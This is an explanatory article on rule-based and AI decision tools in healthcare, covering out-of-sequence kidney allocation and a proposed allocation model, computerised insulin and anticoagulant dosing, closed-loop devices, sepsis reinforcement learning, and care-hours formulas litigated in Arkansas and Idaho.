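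In April 2026, OPTN's board heard that out-of-sequence allocation had fallen since 2025, but the meeting summary gives no number.

Two changes came shortly before the rise. In 2021 OPTN began offering kidneys across wide circles around the donor's hospital instead of within local areas, so staff had to deal with more programmes. Federal regulators also began judging procurement organisations by how many of their organs were transplanted. Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon who worked on the study by Yu and colleagues, said in a joint interview with Miko Yu that workarounds are almost inevitable when organisations face several conflicting pressures (*Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, 2026).

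### What pairs of kidneys reveal

Procurement staff usually explain a departure by saying that the kidney was hard to place. Yu and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at donors who gave two kidneys, one of which went to a patient in the normal order and the other out of sequence. Two kidneys from the same donor should be of similar quality. They found 4,313 such pairs between 2020 and 2024.

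In 2020, staff reached a median of position 393 on the match run before they first skipped a patient for the second kidney of a pair. By 2024, the median was 28. The 2020 figure is imprecise because it comes from only 97 kidneys, but the median had already fallen to 66 in 2021. For all out-of-sequence kidneys, including those without a partner placed in the normal order, the median fell from 466 in 2020 to 29 in 2024. Researchers commonly call a kidney hard to place once it has passed position 100, and by 2024 most departures from the ranking began well before that.

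Staff seldom offered the second kidney to the programme that had just accepted the first, although this would have been the most obvious shortcut. In 2024, only 15% of the second kidneys went to that programme. Over the five years, those that went to a different programme travelled a median of 171 nautical miles, compared with 99 for those that went to the same one. The out-of-sequence kidneys spent 24 hours in cold storage, compared with 19 for their partners. Patients and kidneys survived about equally well in both groups.

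The comparison is limited because the national data do not record damage or unusual anatomy that affects only one kidney of a pair. The right kidney was the one placed out of sequence in 58% of pairs, where chance alone would give about half, so differences between the two kidneys probably mattered in some cases. A programme that had accepted one risky kidney may also have been unwilling to take a second from the same donor. These explanations could account for some of the departures, but they do not explain why staff began to depart from the ranking so much earlier in the list.

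Patients who got the out-of-sequence kidney were also more likely to have private insurance (29% against 23%) and more likely to have a college degree (30% against 26%) than those who got its partner in the normal order. They were less likely to be Black (32% against 40%) and more likely not to have started dialysis (17% against 10%). Among patients who had started dialysis, the median time on it was 2.7 years for out-of-sequence recipients and 4.7 years for the others.

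This pattern can arise without favouritism. Kidneys allocated in the normal order went to patients at a median position of 9, while those allocated out of sequence went to patients at a median position of 462. Since rank depends mainly on waiting time, people further down the list have usually waited less, and patients who join before they need dialysis may also tend to be better off. Whatever the cause, out-of-sequence allocation passed over the patients near the top, who had waited longest.

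Access also depends on where a patient is listed. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* found that a small number of programmes performed a third of the transplants that used kidneys placed out of sequence.

### Whether departures save kidneys

The argument for departing from the list is that giving a kidney to a lower-ranked patient is better than discarding it. *Fixing a Mismatch*, a paper on matching kidneys to patients by age, argues that staff can waste hours offering an older kidney to distant programmes that will all decline it, when a nearby surgeon would have used it at once. Adler said that hardly anyone disputes the need for some way to place organs that might otherwise go unused.

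National figures give little support to the idea that departures have reduced waste. The share of recovered kidneys that were not transplanted rose from 26.6% in 2022 to 27.9% in 2023, according to the *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report*, and the next year's report puts the 2024 figure at 29.3%. Out-of-sequence allocation grew rapidly over the same period. HRSA's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* cites this pattern to dispute the claim that breaking the order prevents waste.

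That answer is inconclusive because discards and attempts at rescue would both rise if procurement organisations recovered more kidneys of doubtful quality, and discards might have risen further without the rescues. A stronger objection is that many of the kidneys did not need rescuing. In the 2020–2023 data, 41% of out-of-sequence kidneys had a KDPI below 50%, which puts them in the better half for quality.

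He and colleagues found that when the trend reversed in 2025 and departures became less common, the proportion of kidneys from adult donors that surgeons used rose from about 70% to 72%. If departures had been saving many kidneys, that proportion should have fallen. However, procurement organisations recovered 1,191 fewer kidneys, and surgeons transplanted 155 fewer. The national system was under heavy scrutiny over patient safety at the time, and Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reported the first fall since 2012 in donations from people who had died. OPTN had also changed the KDPI formula in October 2024. Because of these other changes, the figures cannot isolate the effect of following the list more closely, but they show no sign of the surge in waste that defenders of departures might have predicted.

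Departures from the ranking became less common in every quality band except the poorest, where about 30% of transplanted kidneys still went out of sequence. This pattern would result if staff cut back mainly on unnecessary departures.

Better records would help settle the question. In *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026) studied transplants at the University of Wisconsin but had no standard data on why each kidney was allocated out of order. In the paired study, the most common reason programmes gave in 2024 for declining a kidney before staff departed from the list was "other".

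### The federal response since 2025

Procurement organisations had justified out-of-order offers with a clause in the federal regulation that allows an exception when an organ would otherwise go to waste. HRSA rejected that reading in a letter to OPTN dated 21 February 2025. It said the clause applies only to a transplant centre that has already received an organ, which may give it to somebody else if the intended patient cannot use it.

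In mid-2025, OPTN defined out-of-sequence allocation using five codes that staff enter when they skip a patient. In August, the government opened a public dashboard covering six organs, which showed that 15.2% of allocations in June were out of sequence, according to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* in Becker's Hospital Review. HRSA told OPTN to pause work on extending lung-style scores to other organs until it had dealt with the problem.

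HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) describes the closer monitoring that followed, including new compliance reports for all 55 procurement organisations. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, which uses an invented organisation, shows that each report covers how soon staff began skipping patients, how many hospitals had received an offer by then, and which hospitals got the organs. The reports replace a monthly review of individual cases that, according to HRSA's *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review*, had not led to meaningful action against organisations that broke the rules.

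It is harder to design a lawful route for kidneys that really are at risk of going unused. Under a draft that OPTN's board discussed in January 2026, kidneys that met set criteria would enter an expedited pathway with strict time limits. The board also discussed letting several programmes evaluate such a kidney at the same time, while still allocating it to patients in match-run order. This would save time without letting procurement staff choose the programme freely.

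The previous August, OPTN's data committee had objected that nobody could audit a rule based on time in cold storage, because the system did not reliably record how long a kidney had been in storage when staff first offered it out of sequence. The January proposals therefore defined an offer as an electronic, time-stamped message about a particular donor and patient. In April 2026, several parts of the plan were still in development or on hold. Organisations can test expedited placement until 31 December 2026 under an exception to the normal rules, which OPTN's executive committee extended in September 2025.

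Early results from one such pathway are modest. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Advancements in Action* reports that surgeons transplanted 42% of the pathway's kidneys in 2024 and, after a redesign, 49% in the first quarter of 2025. Recipients' median position on the match run improved from 385 to 95.5. One quarter of data without a comparison group is too little to show that the redesign caused these changes.

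### A model for deciding when a kidney should leave the list

Any expedited pathway needs a way to decide which kidneys should enter it. In October 2026 Pollack and colleagues, a team of engineers and transplant researchers in Boston, proposed a model called the Arbitrator. It uses information about the donor to estimate whether a programme will accept the kidney for one of the first 100 patients on the match run. If acceptance seems unlikely, the model recommends that staff consider departing from the normal order.

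The researchers treated this as a choice between two mistakes. Keeping a kidney on the list when nobody among the first 100 will take it has a cost of 1. Removing a kidney that somebody among them would have taken has a cost of β, which the user chooses. If p is the probability of acceptance within the first 100 positions, then

expected cost of keeping the kidney on the list = 1 − p,

expected cost of taking it off = βp.

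The two expected losses are equal when p = 1/(1+β). The kidney should stay on the list if p is above that threshold and leave if p is below it. The researchers set β at 0.5, which makes an unnecessary departure half as bad as a failure to depart and puts the threshold at two-thirds. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance would therefore leave the list, because the expected loss is 0.4 if it stays and 0.3 if it leaves. With β at 2, the threshold would be one-third and the same kidney would stay. Choosing β means judging how much fairness to give up to avoid waste, and that judgement cannot be derived from transplant data.

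The Arbitrator also checks how certain the estimate of p is. It combines two sets of readable rules. One comes from a decision tree, which sorts kidneys into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. The other has 80 rules selected from a random forest, a model made of many such trees. For each rule, the researchers used a separate sample of kidneys to calculate a 99% confidence interval for the proportion that programmes had accepted early. A rule set makes a recommendation only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold.

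For example, kidneys in one group have a KDPI above 90.5%, heavy scarring and damaged blood vessels. The tree's interval for early acceptance is 3 to 7%, far below the two-thirds threshold, so it recommends departing from the list. Kidneys in another group have a good KDPI but some scarring between their filtering units. The interval for this group is 49 to 71%, which includes the threshold, so the tree makes no recommendation.

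The Arbitrator adopts a recommendation if both rule sets agree on it or if only one rule set makes one. It defers the case if the rule sets contradict each other or if neither makes a recommendation. In a test on 21,574 past kidneys, it resolved 93.5% and deferred 6.5%. The table shows how often the recommendation matched what had happened to the kidney, alongside the results of XGBoost, a more complex model that people cannot easily interpret.

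| Outcome | Share of kidneys | Arbitrator correct | XGBoost correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rule sets agreed | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree made a recommendation | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the forest rules made a recommendation | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Deferred | 6.5% | n/a | 70.4% |

When the rule sets agree, readable rules are almost as accurate as the complex model. But the 93.5% figure includes about 3,000 kidneys for which only one rule set made a recommendation, and the Arbitrator was right on little more than half of those. A stricter version that acted only when the rule sets agreed would resolve 79.4% of cases, and its mistakes would be less serious overall. The stricter version looks like the better starting point for a decision that passes over patients at the top of the list.

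The Arbitrator would have flagged 70% of the 2,738 discarded kidneys in the test data that had a KDPI below 85%. If poorer kidneys are included, the researchers estimate that it could have flagged about 3,700 of the kidneys that went unused in 2023. Flagging a kidney does not ensure that it is transplanted, because someone still has to find a willing programme, and the model does not suggest one.

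The possible downside is large too. The reported error rates imply that the Arbitrator would have taken off the list about 2,400 kidneys that programmes had accepted for one of the first 100 patients. In all, it would have removed roughly 37% of the test kidneys, although surgeons never transplanted many of these. With β at 0.5, departures from the ranking would not be rare.

#### The audit of the rules

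People can read the rules, so they can check them before anyone uses them. The researchers tried this with an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6. The agent chose 20 medical papers and guidance documents and compared them with the 113 rules or groups of rules behind the recommendations. It proposed keeping 62, sending 43 to a doctor for review and reversing eight. Under these proposals, about 81% of the test kidneys would still have been eligible for an automatic decision.

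All eight reversals would keep kidneys on the list when the model would have removed them. Six concern donors with high creatinine, a sign that the kidneys were working poorly shortly before organ recovery. Programmes have tended to refuse such kidneys, but recent studies suggest that selected ones last as well as others. The audit therefore found a case where past refusals may be a poor guide to how long a kidney will last.

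Reversing the recommendation might still be a mistake. In one of these groups, programmes had accepted only 16 to 53% of kidneys early. Unless surgeons change their minds about high creatinine, keeping these kidneys on the list would leave them in cold storage while programmes kept refusing them. The audit was also only a trial. The researchers had encouraged the agent to be permissive, and no clinicians had validated its judgements.

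#### The limits of the model

The Arbitrator was trained on programmes' acceptance decisions, which reflect their caution and incentives as well as the quality of the kidneys. The share of the study's kidneys accepted within the first 100 positions also fell, from 72% in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025. One of the rules applies only to kidneys recovered up to 2019, so it cannot be used for a new donor.

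The researchers also left out donors whose organs had gone out of sequence, which removed many of the cases that a rescue pathway is meant to handle. For 23% of donors, the records showed one early acceptance but not which kidney it was for, so the researchers assigned it by their own rule. They counted every kidney that passed position 100 as a failure, although about a fifth of those in the test were later accepted.

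XGBoost stood in for the human expert on the deferred cases, so the study does not show how well procurement staff would handle these hardest 6.5%, or whether they would trust the model's other recommendations. If staff used the model and took a flagged kidney out of the normal order, nobody would find out whether one of the first 100 patients would have received it. To keep measuring the model's errors, procurement organisations would have to leave some flagged kidneys in the normal order and track what happened.

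## Computer rules that set a patient's dose

Insulin dosing gives much faster feedback than organ allocation, because a blood test an hour or two later shows whether the dose was about right. Many hospitals calculate the dose with a computerised protocol, a detailed rule that turns a patient's measurements into a specific treatment instruction for staff to carry out.

Very ill patients often have high blood glucose, even if they do not have diabetes. Insulin lowers it, but too much causes hypoglycaemia, a glucose level low enough to endanger the heart and brain. Nurses traditionally worked out each change in dose from a printed table. With a computerised protocol, the nurse tests the patient's blood and enters the reading, and the program displays an infusion rate and the time of the next test. The nurse sets the pump to that rate, or decides against it and records why. An alarm sounds when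 the next test is due.

These programs are usually advisory. *Space GlucoseControl system for blood glucose control in intensive care patients* describes a European system in which staff accepted or refused each suggested rate, and the device never changed the rate by itself.

### The insulin rule

A widely used rule comes from a program called Glucommander:

insulin in units per hour = multiplier × (glucose − 60).

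Glucose is measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the multiplier reflects how much insulin the patient needs. At a glucose of 260 and a multiplier of 0.02, the dose is 0.02 × (260 − 60), or 4 units an hour. At 100, a healthy level, the patient still gets 0.8 units an hour, and the dose reaches zero only at 60. Doctors in Atlanta derived the formula from a complicated 1982 set of dosing orders for children. When they plotted the doses, a straight line that reached zero at 60 fitted them well.

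*A Comparison Study of Continuous Insulin Infusion Protocols* (Newton, Smiley and colleagues) and *Computerized intensive insulin dosing can mitigate hypoglycemia and achieve tight glycemic control* (Juneja, Roudebush and colleagues, 2009) both give this formula with a starting multiplier of 0.02. *Outcomes of a cardiothoracic intensive care web-based online intravenous insulin infusion calculator* (2007) describes a version for heart-bypass patients with a starting multiplier of 0.03, which would give the patient at 260 mg/dL 6 units an hour instead of 4.

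The starting value matters less if the program corrects it. One version of the software raises the multiplier by 25% when glucose is above the target range and has fallen by less than 15% since the last test. It lowers the multiplier by 20% when glucose is below the range, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The table applies these rules to an invented patient with a target of 80 to 120 mg/dL.

| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Change since last test | Multiplier | Units per hour |
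|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 260 | n/a | 0.020 | 4.0 |
| 11:00 | 240 | down 8% | 0.025 | 4.5 |
| 12:00 | 190 | down 21% | 0.025 | 3.3 |
| 13:00 | 130 | down 32% | 0.025 | 1.8 |
| 14:00 | 76 | down 42% | 0.020 | 0.3 |

At 11:00 the patient's glucose has barely fallen, from 260 to 240. With a fixed multiplier, that small drop would have reduced the dose to 3.6 units, but the adjustment raises it to 4.5. At 14:00 glucose is too low, so the program lowers the multiplier. Hospitals can also set the program to stop insulin at that point.

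The program also varies the time between tests. In Newton and colleagues' trial, the interval ranged from 20 minutes, when glucose was falling fast, to two hours, when it was stable. If glucose drops too far, the program that Juneja and colleagues studied calculates a rescue dose of concentrated glucose solution, equal to (100 − glucose in mg/dL) × 0.4 millilitres. A patient at 50 mg/dL would get 20 millilitres.

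Alan Morris, an intensive-care physician in Salt Lake City, led much of the early work on computerised protocols. He wanted instructions so explicit that any two clinicians with the same patient data would give the same treatment. His group began with protocols for ventilators and later developed eProtocol-insulin, a program that sets insulin doses. *Coefficient of glucose variation is independently associated with mortality* gives the program's starting dose as 0.0126 × glucose × weight in kilograms ÷ 70. A 70-kilogram patient at 260 mg/dL would start on 3.3 units an hour, and a 105-kilogram patient with the same glucose level on 4.9. The program then adjusts the dose by comparing how fast glucose is falling with how fast it should be falling. Physicians decide whether to start the program and choose its target glucose level.

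### Results with computer-set insulin

Newton and colleagues randomly assigned 153 intensive-care patients in Atlanta and Memphis to Glucommander or a paper table. Nurses adjusted the insulin in both groups and aimed for 80 to 120 mg/dL. Patients on Glucommander reached the target in 4.8 hours on average, compared with 7.8 hours for those on the paper table. After that, 71% of the Glucommander group's readings were in range, compared with 51% of the paper-table group's.

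Tighter control did not improve survival. In the Glucommander group, 26% of patients died in hospital, compared with 22% in the paper group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Glucose fell below 60 at least once in 43% of Glucommander patients and 32% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant either, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. One of the researchers had an ownership interest in Glucommander.

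The target range was also a problem. In 2009, a large international trial, NICE-SUGAR, found that aiming for near-normal glucose in intensive care increased deaths. Guidelines then moved the target for most patients to 140 to 180 mg/dL and advised against aiming below 110. In the hospitals that used eProtocol-insulin, most physicians switched from a target of 95 to one of 115 shortly after the trial. A program can hold patients close to whatever level doctors choose, but doing so does not show that the level is right.

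Results also depend on whether nurses test on time. Juneja and colleagues retrospectively reviewed 4,588 patients in two hospitals, where the program aimed for a glucose level of 80 to 110 mg/dL and called for hourly tests. Glucose fell below 40, the usual threshold for severe hypoglycaemia, in 195 patients (4.25%), some of them more than once. The researchers estimated when each patient had crossed the threshold. One patient's glucose was 110 at noon and 31 at 1:20 pm. A test at 12:55, when it was due, would have shown about 54 and triggered the rescue dose.

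By this estimate, late testing may have contributed to 170 of the 254 severe episodes. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that glucose falls at a steady rate. In 116 episodes the previous reading was above the target range, which suggests that some patients' glucose drops too suddenly for hourly testing to catch.

Definitions of harm vary between papers, so their safety results are hard to compare. *Glucommander* (2005) reports glucose below 40 in 2.6% of 5,080 courses of treatment but classes none of these episodes as severe. The *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine* covered a conference presentation in *Computerized intravenous insulin algorithm virtually eliminates severe hypoglycemia across 19 hospitals* (2026). Despite the title, the analysis found only an association between the software and fewer severe episodes, and hospitals that adopt such software may improve their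 testing and staffing at the same time.

### Anticoagulant doses

Warfarin and similar drugs prevent blood clots, but too high a dose causes bleeding. Staff adjust the dose using the international normalised ratio (INR), a measure of how slowly the blood clots. The ideal dose differs greatly between patients and changes with diet, illness and other medicines, so clinics need to keep testing.

*Multicenter Randomized Study of Computerized Anticoagulant Dosage* (Poller, 1998) compared doses set by a computer with doses set by experienced staff for 285 patients at five European centres. According to Relias Media's *Computers beat out staff*, the staff stopped intervening in the computer's doses after a few weeks. Patients with computer-set doses spent 63% of days in the target range, compared with 53% for patients with staff-set doses.

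Poller, Keown and colleagues (2008) ran a much larger trial to test whether this improved patients' health, reported in *An international multicenter randomized study of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant dosage*. They randomised more than 13,000 patients at 32 centres in 13 countries. One of two commercial programs set the doses for half of each centre's patients, and medical staff set them for the rest. Time in the target range improved at most centres. Patients in the computer group also had fewer clinical events, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.1).

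Among the 3,209 patients taking the drug for a clot in the leg or lung, those with computer-set doses had 24% fewer events (p = 0.001). A benefit in one subgroup is weaker evidence than a benefit in the whole trial, so the safest conclusion is that the programs did at least as well as experienced staff. Even that is valuable, because demand for anticoagulant treatment was overwhelming clinics at the time. The researchers cautioned that other programs would need their own tests.

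### AI-set doses in recent trials

Newer systems learn dosing patterns from patient records instead of applying a formula that doctors wrote. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, tested one on 149 people with type 2 diabetes in three Shanghai hospitals. Each day the system used the patient's records to recommend insulin doses for the next 24 hours. Physicians reviewed the recommendations on their morning rounds and could change them. In the comparison group, senior specialists with more than ten years' experience set the doses.

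Over five days, patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and patients in the specialists' group spent 73.6%. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI would pass if it was no more than 6 percentage points worse. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so the AI passed, but the trial did not show that it was better than the specialists. Nobody in either group had a glucose reading below 40 mg/dL.

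Physicians adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations. The eight overrides are too few to show whether physicians improved the doses they changed. The trial excluded patients with severe infections or serious heart, liver or kidney disease, and those having surgery. Overrides might be more common and more necessary in these patients.

Few other systems have been tested in a randomised trial. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found only seven such trials for insulin, including the one in Shanghai. None showed an increase in severe hypoglycaemia, but most were small and short. Evidence is also limited for other drugs with a narrow gap between an effective dose and a toxic one. *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?*, a 2026 review, found that most studies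 measured how accurately a model predicted doses, not whether patients did better.

The main result of some pilots so far is about whether doctors and patients accept the system. A Chinese team tested an autonomous AI agent that prescribed a drug to stem-cell transplant patients to prevent donor immune cells from attacking their bodies. The team's paper, *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons*, reports that physicians and patients could be receptive to the idea. This result does not measure whether the prescriptions improved patients' health.

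Another pilot, of the CURATE.AI system, kept the physician in charge. *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* explains that the system first learned how each patient responded to different doses. It then made a recommendation at each monthly visit, and the researchers recorded whether the physician agreed. If the physician changed another medicine for the same condition, the patient had to leave this phase of the study, because the system would have needed to learn their response again. Physicians often change several medicines at once in ordinary practice, so this could limit the system's use.

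### Closed loops

A closed-loop device measures the patient and automatically adjusts the treatment while staff supervise. Its output takes effect unless they override it. The table describes typical designs.

| Treatment | What the device measures | What the device changes | What people set and watch | If the signal fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Glucose under the skin, every few minutes | Insulin from a pump | The patient or clinician sets the target and background dose, and often enters meals | The pump returns to a preset background dose and alerts the user |
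| Anaesthesia | Electrical activity in the brain | The flow of anaesthetic | The anaesthetist sets the depth of anaesthesia and dose limits, and watches blood pressure | The device holds a safe rate or hands control back to the anaesthetist |
| Ventilation | Oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath | Breathing rate, pressure or oxygen | Staff set target ranges and limits, and watch the patient's breathing | The device keeps its last settings and sounds an alarm until staff take over |

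A false reading can be more dangerous than a missing one. An insulin pump can detect when its glucose sensor stops transmitting. If the sensor reads too high, however, the pump may deliver insulin that the patient does not need, and the signal may not reveal the mistake. Dose limits reduce the danger, and a finger-prick test can check a reading that does not match how the patient looks or feels.

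Most commercial insulin systems still rely on users to enter their meals, because insulin works too slowly to catch up with a sudden rise in glucose. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a pilot of AIDANET, a system that can work without this information. Six adults with type 1 diabetes used it for a week in their everyday lives, while the researchers monitored them remotely. Without meal entries, their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL 67.7% of the time. When participants gave the system a simplified signal at meals, the figure rose to 70.5%.

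AIDANET's dosing program is a small neural network that imitates a larger, conventional controller. In 99% of cases its small automatic doses were within about 0.03 units of the larger controller's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70. Because doctors already understand that controller, the network is easier to check than one that learns its own dosing strategy. But a test on six people over one week is too small and short to reveal rare failures.

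### Why staff follow these instructions

In the Shanghai trial, physicians accepted almost every dose, and anticoagulant staff stopped intervening within weeks. One reason may be that staff can soon see whether the program is working. A nurse who doubts an insulin dose can give it, test again within the hour and correct it. Juneja and colleagues found that patients with severe hypoglycaemia took an average of 28 minutes to return to a blood glucose above 70 mg/dL. Severe hypoglycaemia can do harm in that time, but most dosing errors are much smaller and easier to reverse.

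A shared target also helps. Staff may disagree about the best glucose range, but once the physician has chosen one, they have little reason to argue about each hourly dose. Anticoagulant clinics get slower feedback, since warfarin takes days to have its full effect, but they too have an agreed target and repeated tests. The programs also save work. Nurses at one hospital that adopted Glucommander liked that it scheduled the tests and did the calculations for them.

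High compliance could mean that staff are checking the doses carefully, or it could reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Staff have more reason to depart from a protocol when it leaves out something that matters for their patient. *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care*, a study of how intensive-care staff take patients off ventilators, notes that protocols often cannot account for local resources and the complications of everyday practice. Deciding whether a patient can breathe without a machine requires many more facts than the few an insulin program needs to choose its next dose.

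### Sepsis policies learned from past records

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, fluids and often vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They disagree about how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors, so researchers have tried to learn better policies from the records of past patients.

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the best long-term results. It groups patients into states according to their measurements and estimates the value of each treatment in each state:

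Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)].

Here Q(s, a) is the value of giving treatment a to a patient in state s, and E is the expected value. The reward r is the immediate result, s′ is the patient's next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best treatment in that state. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later results. The learned policy recommends the treatment with the highest value.

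The reward for an insulin dose could be a glucose reading an hour later, but in sepsis the result that matters is survival, which may not be known for weeks. If the policy sets doses every four hours for three days, it makes 18 decisions before receiving one reward. The value of the first dose of fluid therefore depends on a long chain of estimates about what happens next. Blood pressure gives faster feedback, but a treatment can improve it without improving the patient's chance of survival.

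Past records can also mislead the program about cause and effect. Doctors give the most vasopressors to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. If the records include everything that worried the doctor, the program can compare patients who were equally ill. But if the doctor acted on a sign that nobody recorded, such as cold, mottled skin, the program may wrongly learn that high doses cause deaths.

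Testing the finished policy on old records is just as hard, because they show only what happened under the treatment that doctors chose. Researchers can look for patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have recommended. If each decision independently had an 80% chance of matching the policy, all 18 would match for about 1.8% of patients (0.8¹⁸), or about 360 of 20,000. If the chance were 50%, all 18 would match for about one patient in 262,000, so there would probably be no such patient in the records. Statistical methods can also use partial matches, but the estimate may then depend heavily on a few patients.

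Even an insulin policy is hard to judge from past cases. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a learned policy called GLUCOSE. The researchers asked two senior specialists to recommend hourly doses for small samples of past patients. The specialists could see how each patient's glucose had responded, while GLUCOSE was given only the patient's current state. Its doses differed from the specialists' average by 0.9 units an hour, and the treating doctors' doses differed by 1.97. On data from outside the original set, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24. GLUCOSE came closer to expert opinion than the treating doctors did, but no patient received its doses. For sepsis, where experts disagree about the right treatment, matching their opinions would be even weaker evidence that a policy works.

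Only a trial in which the policy guides real treatment can show whether patients do better. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) notes that most intensive-care studies focus on developing models instead. Such a trial would be riskier than one for insulin, because staff cannot quickly remove excess fluid from a patient's lungs or undo organ damage caused by low blood pressure.

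A trial would also need to measure whether the advice changed what clinicians did. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians worked through a sepsis case with several kinds of AI information. When they agreed with the AI, it was most often because they had already reached the same view, and the AI made them more confident. Less often, a clinician without a plan adopted the AI's. A high rate of agreement may therefore overstate a system's influence.

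Clinicians may be most open to advice on the decisions that are hardest for an algorithm to learn from patient records. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* presented a sepsis case to three physicians and two other senior practitioners. They saw little need for AI in routine first steps, such as initial fluids and antibiotics, but were more open to it for later fluids and the choice of vasopressor, often on condition that they could trust the underlying data.

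## Formulas that decide how much care a person receives

Unlike an insulin program, a formula that sets hours of help at home gets no quick feedback on whether the amount was right. Someone with too few hours may skip meals, fall or move into a nursing home months later, and perhaps nobody will connect that to the formula.

The process usually starts with an assessor, who visits or phones and fills in a questionnaire. Can the person wash without help? Do they forget to take their medicines? A formula then turns the answers into an amount of care. Some formulas sort people into categories and give everyone in a category the same number of hours. Others add up a budget:

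budget = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where each x is an answer and each w is the money attached to it. Insurers' models compare the patient with past patients and predict a length of stay, which can become the date when payment ends.

Categories can magnify small differences in the answers. Suppose people who need help with three daily tasks get 20 hours of care a week and people who need help with four get 30. A woman who needs help with three other tasks and can dress herself only on good days would get ten fewer hours a week if the assessor recorded that she can dress herself.

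The assessor may realise that the result is wrong. What happens next depends on whether the person who met the patient can change it.

### Home care in Arkansas

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how much help disabled people on Medicaid needed with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Medicaid is the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In January 2016 the state merged two home-care programmes into one, ARChoices, and began setting hours of help with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*, the federal government had approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

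Nurses still asked the questions, but the formula assigned each person to a tier with a fixed number of hours of care. According to midpage (2017), a legal database, nurses had commonly approved up to 56 hours a week before the new system removed their discretion. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), Colin Lecher of The Verge reported that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

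Seven people sued in state court in January 2017. They alleged that the formula had reduced their hours of care by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Many others among the programme's roughly 8,800 participants also lost hours, but the average for the whole programme may have been different.

The litigation exposed mistakes that patients could not have found alone. Lecher reported that a software vendor had installed a version of the formula that failed to account for diabetes. Another coding error, involving cerebral palsy, produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly lowering their hours. The questionnaire could also produce misleading answers, as when an assessor recorded that a patient had no foot problems because the patient's foot had been amputated. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who brought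 the case, also found that people's scores varied widely between assessments even though their condition had not changed.

The courts intervened because of how the state had introduced the formula. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that in 2016 a federal judge, D. Price Marshall, ruled that the state had not given participants adequate notice of the change. In the state case, the plaintiffs won a temporary restraining order, which the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld in November 2017.

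On 14 May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the formula until it had properly adopted a rule. Three days later, a legislative subcommittee backed an emergency rule that would let the state keep using it, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018). Griffen again ordered the state to stop on 21 May and held it in contempt of court two days later, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The state's highest court overturned the contempt finding in April 2019. In a dissent quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Justice Kemp wrote that the department appeared to have got around Griffen's order "by running to the legislature".

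None of these rulings decided how many hours of care a person with cerebral palsy should get. A state that gave proper notice and followed the rule-making procedure could lawfully have adopted the same formula with the same errors.

Arkansas could not simply return to the old system either. A federal Medicaid official told the state in an email that it "may not use nurse discretion" to set hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The official said the agency would not approve a subjective method. That position has some merit, because two nurses may give different hours to people with the same needs. But De Liban's evidence suggests that the formula had not removed the inconsistency, since its results still depended on how an assessor answered each question.

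By January 2019 the state was using another questionnaire and algorithm, the Arkansas Independent Assessment, to decide who qualified. It soon led to another lawsuit. According to KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*, one woman who had received care since 2015 appealed against losing her place, and the state ended her services on the day her letter arrived. The plaintiffs alleged that federal rules required the state to continue services during an appeal.

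### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho used a weighted-sum formula to set annual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In July 2011 it changed the variables, the weights and the constant, and many budgets fell. Notices to participants gave the new amount but no reason for the reduction, according to midpage (2015). Participants in the class action K.W. v. Armstrong said the state had called its method a secret and had cut some benefits by as much as 42%, Courthouse News reported.

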